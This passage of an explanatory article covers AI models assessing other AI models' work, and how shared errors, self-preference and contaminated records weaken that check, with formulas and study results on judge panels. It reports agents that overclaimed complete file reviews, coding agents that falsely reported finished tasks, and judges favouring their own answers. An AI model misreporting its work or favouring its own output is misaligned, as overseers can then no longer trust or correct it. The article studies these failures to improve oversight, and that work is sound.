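# AI assessment of AI work when both share the same errors

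## How an assessment of results loses its independence

AI assessment of AI work means using one AI system to judge how well another did a task. The work may be a marked essay, a change to a computer program, a summary of a patient's hospital stay, or an answer that a developer will use to train its next model. People used to do most of this checking, with some help from automatic tests, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported that 47% of respondents work at organisations whose coding agents review their own code. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that universities are exploring AI marking to reduce their staff's workload.

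People assess results to find mistakes and change whatever caused them, so the assessor has to notice mistakes that the worker missed. The producing model is the AI system whose work or decision is being assessed, and the assessing model is the AI system that judges how it turned out. Ground truth is the correct answer or the actual result, established without relying on either model. A shared error is a case that the producing model gets wrong and the assessing model accepts because it makes the same mistake, so the error goes uncorrected.

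### How a language model comes to act as a judge

A language model predicts what text is likely to follow the text it is given. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows how researchers can use these predictions to measure properties of text. If they ask the model whether a student's study goal is specific or vague, the most likely next word is "specific" or "vague", and that word serves as a label.

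An AI judge works from a prompt that describes the task and contains the work to judge. The prompt usually also includes a rubric, which describes what earns each score. In the rubric that Fang and colleagues use, a goal such as "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal that names the day of the tutorial and the five articles to read for it scores 2. The model returns a score or a yes/no verdict, and other software stores it. The judge is therefore an ordinary language model with a page of instructions, and it isn't guaranteed to know more than the model it is judging.

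*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic, compares language models as graders with code and human experts. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and objective, but they reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Language models can grade open-ended work at scale, but their judgments vary from run to run and need calibration against human judgments.

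Cost is the plainest reason to use AI graders. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had people without special expertise grade 47 school essays, which took about five hours. A language model with a single rubric graded at least as accurately and, by the researchers' rough estimate, took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Speed and volume matter as much as cost. When a model produces more work in a day than a team can read in a month, the work will often go unchecked unless an AI checks it.

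### The chain from work to correction

Feedback on results passes through five steps and can fail at any of them. For example, a kitchen appliance maker might receive thousands of customer letters a week and want to know whether each writer reports an injury.

1. A model produces work. Here the producing model marks each letter yes or no.
2. Something happens in the world. The safety team phones everyone whose letter got a yes, and everyone else receives a standard apology, including any customer whose burn the model overlooked.
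3. Someone, or some system, records the result. The case file holds the mark, the reply, and the letter or a summary of it.
4. An assessor judges the record. At the end of the month the assessing model goes through a sample of files and decides whether each mark was right.
5. The verdict changes the next round of work. If many marks were wrong, staff rewrite the instructions or retrain the model. If few were, they leave it alone and perhaps give it more to do.

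A result is easy to confuse with the record of it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, ends its session by announcing that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. That reservation is close to an independent outcome, which here means a result that arises, and enters the record, without passing through the judgment of the producing model or a similar one. For the letters, an independent outcome might be a hospital bill that reaches the company's insurer, since the bill arrives regardless of how any model reads the letter.

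In the fifth step, a single bad verdict becomes a lasting one. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) studied agents that improve a piece of work over many rounds, with a verdict after each round on whether to keep the latest change. It measured how often the loop accepted changes that brought no gain or did damage. With a separate AI judge, this rate was 0.44 on a task whose true measure of success was hidden from the judge, and zero on a task where anyone could check the work against a written specification. When agents judged their own changes, the rate was 0.50 even on the task with the visible specification. A separate judge helped to the extent that success was visible in the work itself. An assessing model can see that a letter mentions a burn, but it cannot tell from the letter whether a customer with "a sore hand" later needed surgery.

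### Three ways in which the check stops being independent

Both models may make the same mistake without one influencing the other, just as two pupils who learned a wrong date from the same misprinted textbook would mark each other's answers correct. Suppose the models must decide whether a customer's letter reports an injury, and the customer writes that the kettle "left a mark on my son's arm". The producing model reads this as a complaint about staining and answers no. The assessing model reads the letter afresh, misreads it the same way, and confirms the answer.

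Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied almost exactly this arrangement, with pairs of models judging the same fixed claims. Agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model that accepts both the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and its opposite has made a contradiction that anyone can spot without knowing arithmetic. But if two models both accept the claim and reject its opposite, their answers are consistent and show no sign of the error. The researchers tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. On average, disagreement with a second model exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

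Apart from sharing errors, an assessing model may show self-preference, a tendency to score its own work above equally good work by others. This is hard to establish, because a model that approves its own wrong answer may not know the right one, which would make the approval a shared mistake rather than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. With the letters, the test would be whether the assessing model rejects a wrong "no" that another model has marked and explained, but accepts the same "no" with its own explanation. Some evidence of such leniency comes from medicine, where every AI judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer more favourably than outside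 judges did.

A competent, impartial assessor can still fail if the record it relies on is false. This can happen with a contaminated record, which is an account of the result that the producing model, or a similar one, wrote or influenced. Suppose the producing model marks each letter and also files a one-line summary of it ("customer complains of a stain"), and the assessing model sees the summary but not the letter. If the summary contains the same misreading that led to a wrong mark, even a perfect assessor would confirm that mark.

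Agents often give unreliable accounts of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required reading a set of files, and compared each final report with a log of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. The reports on 80.4% of these incomplete runs were misleading because they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An assessor could have caught the gap by checking the log, but would have had little evidence of it from the report alone.

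Work can pass its tests and still be incomplete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for some kinds of table the code stopped before creating the indexes.

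Even a hedged claim can contaminate a later model's output. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model added a hedged, unsupported diagnosis to hospital notes and a different model summarised the patient's stay. The diagnosis reappeared in 16% to 25% of the main model's summaries, depending on the type of diagnosis, while the usual quality scores barely changed.

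This can happen to human assessors too. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about public comments on proposed US regulations, is a real case similar to the example of the letters, because a model supplied every label. One of its authors checked a sample by hand and upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. The annotator could see the model's label while deciding, so *DOCKET* describes the check as verification and not as a blind second reading. The result suggests that gross errors are rare, but it probably overstates how often a person working from the comments alone would have chosen the same labels.

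These problems need different remedies. Using a model from another developer may remove leniency and some shared mistakes, but it doesn't correct a false summary. Giving the assessing model the original letter solves that problem but doesn't correct the misreading of "left a mark".

### Random and systematic error

Whether more checking helps depends on the kind of error. Random error, as Fang and colleagues define it, has no consistent direction. It can arise when a text is ambiguous, when a human reader's judgment varies, or when a language model answers differently on a second run because it often chooses among likely words partly by chance. Systematic error goes in the same direction each time, as when a model scores everything higher than people do or misreads one topic whenever it comes up.

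Random error averages out over repeated readings, but systematic error does not. Suppose the producing model misreads any letter one time in ten, purely by chance, and the company has it read each letter three times and keeps the majority answer. The final mark is wrong only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, which happens about 2.8% of the time. But if the model always takes "left a mark" to mean a stain, every reading repeats the mistake, and more readings don't help. Fang and colleagues warn that systematic error can mislead an analysis even when the sample is large. The company could check a million letters and still get a figure for injuries that is very precise but wrong.

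An assessing model can catch a systematic error in the producing model if it does not share that error. When both share it, adding more assessors that also share it does not help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges also tended to choose "contradiction" wrongly. It was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items, but it accounted for 51% of the wrong verdicts on the items that all nine got wrong.

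Leniency and contaminated records also behave like systematic error, because a judge that favours its own work is biased towards accepting it every time, and a false summary misleads each new reader in the same way.

### What an imperfect check still catches

An AI assessor can still be useful even when it is closely related to the model that produced the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers found 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by one model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session without the conversation that had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. The outside model may have helped because it was different or just because it was a better reviewer, and Song's data cannot separate the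 two. The test may also overstate how well a model finds its own mistakes, since a model may be more likely to notice planted errors than errors it made itself.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tried 60 versions of an AI judge on 600 answers to very hard exam questions, and the versions averaged 96.5% accuracy. The judges were given the verified answer to each question, so they had to compare answers rather than solve the questions themselves. The researchers also treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the versions agreed on it, which was the case for 553 of the 600 items. They acknowledge that a mistake made by nearly every version would therefore have been counted as correct.

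A judge's accuracy does not show whether it erred by failing good work or by passing bad work. The difference matters for correction because only bad work that passes goes uncorrected. On the items where nearly all the versions agreed, some models made only a few errors, all by passing wrong answers, while other models erred only by failing correct ones.

AI assessors should be compared with real human assessors, whose limits are well known. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists fatigue, lapses of attention and limited expertise among the sources of human error. In the RAND study, the AI grader's average error on school essays was 3 percentage points lower than that of the non-experts, but there were only three non-experts, and the result may not hold for people with more training. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used AI judges to mark answers to riddles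 from many cultures, found that the judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. However, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and they rejected more than a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

People share biases too. Examiners who trained together may reward the same style, and doctors from one school may overlook the same rare disease. The difference with AI is mostly scale, because a company that sends every letter through one model applies the same habits to all of them, whereas several clerks would have differed a little.

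Most of the letters would get no second look without the assessing model, so even a weak check is a gain. It becomes a loss if managers take the model's approval as confirmation and withdraw the people who would have caught the errors it misses, or stop collecting the outcomes that would have revealed them. Few organisations will know whether their check is a gain or a loss unless they test the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

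## The arithmetic of shared errors

The number of mistakes an assessing model catches depends on how often each model is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same cases. In the simplest arrangement, both models answer the same yes/no question about every item, and a person checks each item where they disagree. The appliance maker would work this way if the assessing model read every letter afresh and staff phoned the customer whenever the models disagreed about an injury. A wrong mark would then go uncaught only when both models got the letter wrong.

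### How often both models are wrong

Let A equal 1 for a letter that the producing model gets wrong and 0 for any other letter, and let B do the same for the assessing model. The average of A is the producing model's error rate, p, and the average of B is the assessing model's error rate, q. The product AB equals 1 only if both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of shared errors. The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

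Cov(A, B) = P(both wrong) − pq

The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B, which are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Substituting and rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term pq is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for pairs of models judging false claims, but it holds for any set of yes/no cases.

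Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the rate of shared errors is at most min(p, q). This also limits ρ, which can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.69, even if the producing model also errs on every letter that the assessing model gets wrong.

The share of the producing model's errors that disagreement exposes is

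1 − P(both wrong)/p

Gorbett and colleagues divide by the smaller of the two error rates instead.

Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of letters. The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of p + q − 2P(both wrong), where p and q are the two models' error rates.

| ρ | Both wrong | Producing model's errors exposed | Letters with disagreement | Wrong marks among agreed letters |
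|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

When both error rates equal p, the exposed share simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p = 0.1, each increase of 0.1 in ρ lowers the exposed share by nine percentage points. The average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, roughly 0.25 to 0.4 depending on the method and the pairing, would leave between about a third and a half of the errors unexposed.

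The last column matters to anyone who treats agreement as confirmation. With independent errors, a mark that both models support is wrong about once in 80 letters. At ρ = 0.8, it is wrong about once in 12, barely better than the one in ten the company would get with no check.

### What a fall in alarms can mean

The producing model is equally bad in every row of the table, yet the number of disagreements per thousand letters falls from 180 to 36. A similar drop could occur if the company replaced its assessing model with one that was just as accurate but more similar to the producing model. Staff would then have far fewer letters to look into, and a manager who watched only the number of alarms would probably mistake this for progress.

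It might be real progress. If both models were wrong on only 1.8% of letters and their errors were independent, they would also disagree on about 36 letters in a thousand. The company can't tell these situations apart by counting the alarms or by investigating them. In both cases, staff who phone the 36 customers will find that the producing model was wrong about half the time and the assessing model the other half. The situations differ in the 964 letters that nobody looks into, where the expected number of wrong marks is less than one with accurate, independent models but 82 at ρ = 0.8.

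Reviewing disagreements is still worthwhile, since it corrects 18 marks. But the review provides almost no information about how many errors both models missed. To estimate that number, someone has to establish ground truth for some of the letters where the models agree.

### When a more accurate assessor catches less

A company choosing an assessing model will probably compare candidates by accuracy, which can lead it to choose the weaker check. Suppose the producing model gets 100 letters in a thousand wrong. One candidate assessor gets only 50 wrong, but all 50 are among the producing model's 100. Another gets 100 wrong, but its errors are independent of the producing model's.

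The more accurate candidate exposes 50 of the 100 wrong marks. It raises no false alarms, because it is never wrong when the producing model is right. The less accurate candidate shares only 10 errors with the producing model, so it exposes 90 wrong marks, but it also disagrees with 90 correct ones. Staff would have to look into 180 letters instead of 50, and the 130 extra letters would yield 40 more corrections. The extra work seems worthwhile if a missed burn could lead to a product recall, but not if the marks only feed a monthly chart.

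The choice also depends on what happens after a disagreement. If a person settles each one correctly, the independent candidate is better, because it leaves errors on 1% of letters, compared with 5% for the more accurate candidate. If the company automatically adopts the assessing model's answer instead, the final error rate is the assessing model's own, which is 5% for the more accurate candidate and 10% for the independent one.

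The assessor's accuracy still matters. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse assessor may have a higher error rate, which can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. In the formula, a higher q raises the chance term pq even as a lower ρ shrinks the other term. An assessor that is independently wrong on 40% of letters would expose only 60% of the producing model's errors, and most of its alarms would be false.

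### Why agreement data cannot reveal shared errors

All these calculations start from known error rates, and measuring those rates requires ground truth. The rates are harder to estimate for a company that has only the two models' answers, and collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a short proof. Let θ be the true share of letters that report an injury. Take any pattern of answers, such as a yes from one model and a no from the other. Let f₁ be its frequency among letters that report an injury and f₀ its frequency among the rest. Its overall frequency, which the company can observe, is

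(1 − θ)f₀ + θf₁

If f₀ and f₁ both equal the observed frequency, the equation holds for every θ between 0 and 1, so the answers are compatible with an injury in none of the letters, all of them, or any share in between.

This solution treats the models' answers as unrelated to the truth, which nobody would believe of a model in use, but the weak assumptions one might add to exclude it don't help. Chen and colleagues show that the range stays at 0 to 1 even if injury letters must get at least as many yes answers as other letters, because equality satisfies that condition. The problem remains even when the models are clearly useful, as the 964 agreed letters illustrate. It also arises with the pairs of opposite claims that Gorbett and colleagues used, where swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns a correct agreement into a shared error without changing any answers.

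Scores on a scale have the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every judge gives two extra points to replies with a warm tone, the scores are the same as if warm replies really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the judges' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error common to all of them without an outside measure of quality or some further assumption.

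They also show what disagreement does measure. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, with all the parts independent of each other. For a panel of J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's mean. The shared part doesn't appear in the second line. Take four judges with no shared error and Var(u) = 4. The average score has an error variance of 1, and the expected disagreement is 3. If instead Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.4, the error variance is still 1 but the disagreement is only 0.3. The second panel looks ten times as harmonious and is no more reliable.

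A common shortcut in auditing AI judges is to use a stronger model's scores in place of the truth. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the stronger model's errors are random and unrelated to the judges' errors, they look exactly like an error shared by all the judges, so the audit overstates the shared error. If the stronger model instead has the same bias as the judges, subtracting its scores from theirs cancels the bias, and the audit understates the shared error. It is hard to tell which has happened without knowing something about the stronger model's errors.

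### Estimating error rates without the truth

Statisticians have estimated error rates without ground truth for decades. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each observer departs from these answers. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

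The standard form of this method relies on conditional independence. Once the true answer is fixed, one observer's mistake must not make another observer's mistake any more or less likely. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, write the assumption for K judges with votes J₁ to J_K and a true label Y as

P(J₁, …, J_K | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(J_K | Y)

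For the letters, this means that when a letter reports an injury, the assessing model is just as likely to miss it whether the producing model missed it or caught it. If that is so, the models can agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the letter reports an injury, and their accuracy can be worked out from how often they agree.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if they are applied to two populations with different rates of the disease. Two yes/no tests have four possible combinations of results, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, or six in total. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: the share of sick people in each population, and a false positive and a false negative rate for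 each test. Solving for these uses all six numbers, leaving none to check the assumption that the tests' errors are independent.

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. But their own example used two related tests, both skin tests for tuberculosis, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated the tests' false negative rates at 3.4% and 3.1%. Another analysis, of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, gave 3.0% and 3.3%. The method therefore did well here, but we know this only because the cultures provided evidence from outside both skin tests.

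Hui and Walter's method would do badly with the letters at ρ = 0.8. Suppose 5% of letters about toasters and 20% of letters about kettles report an injury, and each model is wrong on 10% of letters, whether or not the letter reports an injury. With plenty of letters, the method would estimate each model's error rate at 1.8%, and the injury rates at 12.6% for toasters and 25.1% for kettles. These estimates fit the observed answers perfectly, so the company could not tell from the data that the true error rate is more than five times the estimate.

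The size of the bias depends on how strong the correlation is. In the same example, the estimated error rate would be 8.9% at ρ = 0.1 and 5.7% at ρ = 0.4. This may be why medical statisticians disagree about how much the assumption matters. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance‐Rynard and Walter, 1997) found that the bias is often relatively small, but can be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests produce many false positives. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found a generally small bias when a hidden factor had a moderate effect on both tests. Screening letters for rare injuries is closer to the case where the bias can be more serious.

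Even dissimilar tests can make correlated errors if some cases are hard for all of them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests may measure the same biological marker, and that every test may also be more sensitive to severe disease than to mild disease. Likewise, a letter that mentions only "a sore hand" is hard for any reader, so two models with no common training could both miss it.

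A third assessor makes the calculation possible in a single population, but it can make the result unfair. Suppose two identical models are wrong on the same 10% of letters, and a clerk is wrong on 5%, independently. The method of Dawid and Skene would estimate an error rate of zero for both models, since they never contradict each other, and would count every disagreement with them as the clerk's mistake. The clerk, who is the most accurate of the three, would appear to be the least accurate, with an error rate of 14%.

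Partial dependence has a milder effect in the same direction. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated groups of three and four observers and found that the method underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent ones. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for three tests and states that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

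Gorbett and colleagues tried the method on language models. They estimated each model's error rate from agreement alone and took the smaller rate in each pair as a ceiling on the rate of shared errors. No pair could exceed this ceiling if the estimates were correct, but 51 of 78 pairs did when the models judged the sentiment of film reviews, because the method had counted shared mistakes as correct answers. Only 9 of 105 pairs exceeded it on short factual statements, so the failure is far from universal. But a company would need ground truth to know whether the method fails on its own task.

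Adding more judges does not necessarily help either. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge does better than chance, but a rule that assumes the judges are independent still gets a fixed share of answers wrong, however many judges are added. Sometimes most of the judges agree on the wrong answer, and the rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. In the same case, a rule that accounted for how the judges' answers actually depend on one another would make almost no errors.

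That pattern is hard to identify. Torrance explains that four observers give 15 independent numbers and nine unknowns, which leaves some information for testing the model. But according to a summary from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, Albert and Dodd found in 2004 that the estimates are sensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence, and that the data can rarely show which pattern is right. Some newer methods, such as *CARE* (2026), avoid ground truth by modelling shared influences like a preference for long answers, but they then rely on that model. The alternative is to establish the truth for a small share of cases, which made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern in Albert and Dodd's later work.

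## How far different AI models make the same mistakes

Anyone who knows the correct answers for a task can measure how far two models' errors overlap on it. Researchers have done this for several hundred models, mostly on exam questions and short judgments about text, and nearly every pair they tested shared more mistakes than expected by chance. They disagree about how much it helps to have a model's work assessed by a model from a different developer.

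### Two models with the same wrong answer

The largest comparison uses two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face, which record models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, which covers 71 models and gives three wrong options per question, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, which covers 349 models and usually gives nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

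These figures matter for correction because two models that give the same wrong answer produce no disagreement for anyone to investigate, whereas different wrong answers do. They are not error correlations, because they leave out how often two models fail on the same question. On yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, the figure would always be 100%. The one-third chance baseline is also probably too low. Exam writers choose some wrong options because they are tempting, so two students who independently got a question wrong would pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time.

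When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and other characteristics. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than company. The estimated match rate there is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

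In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted their own ratings from the models' to get each model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which look like errors shared by both models. Afrin and Shihab found the same effect with random errors in a stronger model's scores.

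Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had failed. If a judge's accuracy lay between those of two models being compared, the gap between them would look smaller than it really was.

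Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that takes account of accuracy and of which wrong answer each model prefers. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The result is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They average this over all questions and compare it with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

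similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they instead agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is about 0.42, where zero means they are no more alike than independent models.

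Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The effect resembles self-preference but extends to any model that makes similar mistakes.

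Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could produce part of this trend. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded mistakes may come from questions where the key is wrong. On those questions, two good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

The models in both studies are also old. Goel and colleagues used judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generations, which their developers have since replaced. Studies from 2026 found strongly correlated errors in newer models too, but they used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether the overlap has grown.

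### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If one AI judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority view. How much this helps depends on the error correlation. Suppose k judges score the same work, each judge's error has variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score's error is then

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

An average of n independent judges would have an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

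n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but to only one when their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). As the number of judges, k, grows, the equivalent number of independent judges, n, approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the study took their majority label as the truth. The average error correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent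 judges, and five would have been equivalent to about two.

The study repeated the test on three other datasets and also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if judges with the same error rates had erred independently:

| Task | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
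| Inference (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine judges never clearly beat its best member. A company could not simply use the best judge instead, because it would need ground truth to identify that judge. On the MNLI task, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely followed those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items they all agreed on, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

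More complex ways of combining the votes hardly improved on a plain majority. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority's 72.0%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers, reached 72.2%. Either method's best result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid and Skene's closed about a tenth of the gap to the independent panel. A method that weights judges by how their errors correlate closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but fell below the plain majority on AlphaNLI. When every judge is wrong, no rule for choosing among their answers can find the right one. Gorbett and colleagues cite Josef Chen's 2026 study of 67 leading models, which likewise found that how often all the models fail together limits the gain from voting.

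Human panels appear to provide about twice as many effectively independent labels as AI panels. *Nine Judges* estimates 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels for every ten human labels per item on the three datasets with a hundred annotators, which implies an average error correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.17. The estimate comes from drawing ten of the hundred labels at random, as if the annotators were interchangeable, and not from testing real panels. The comparison also favours people, because the "true" label is the majority view of those same annotators.

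### Panels that do better

A panel at Amazon had almost the same effective number of judges and was more accurate than any of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. They made 21 judges by giving three prompts to each of seven models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right on about 95% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

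The labels used as the correct answers are biased in this panel's favour. Each product came with a label from the system that generated its description. The researchers accepted that label without a human check whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert later reviewed 400 of these cases and overturned 12, all where the judges had been split. If that rate holds throughout, about 2% of all the labels are wrong in the panel's favour, and its real accuracy is nearer 93%. The best single judge would match that only if it was right on at least half of the cases where the majority and the label were both wrong. The panel's advantage is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than it looks.

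Two panels with the same effective number can perform very differently, because ρ describes pairs of judges and a majority vote depends on the whole group. Suppose three judges each get 10% of the appliance maker's letters wrong, and any two of them share errors on 4% of letters. Then ρ is 0.33 and the three are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. If the shared errors all fall on the same 4% of letters, the majority is wrong on 4%. But if each pair shares a different 4%, the majority is wrong on 12%, which is worse than any judge alone. The effective number therefore measures how redundant a panel is, not whether it will be more accurate than its best member.

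*CARE* tries to remove the judges' shared biases before combining their scores. It looks for a few hidden factors that would explain why the scores rise and fall together, then treats one as the true quality and the others as shared biases. On a set of peer reviews, one of the bias factors was related to the length of the review. Across 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges, *CARE* reduced error by up to 26.8%.

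That figure compares *CARE* with a majority vote. On the same dataset, a simple average of the scores was much better than the majority vote, and *CARE* improved on the average by about 9%. On a dataset of preferences between answers, one version of the method was less accurate than a majority vote, at 54% against 63%.

The larger risk is that *CARE* may misidentify which factor is quality. By default, the version for numerical scores picks the factor that most strongly influences all the judges. If every judge strongly favored long answers, the method could treat that preference as quality and remove real differences in quality as bias. A small set of human ratings can identify the quality factor, but then the correction no longer relies on the judges' scores alone.

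### Assessors from another model family

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model or training line. Three of the 2026 studies compared error correlations within and across families:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
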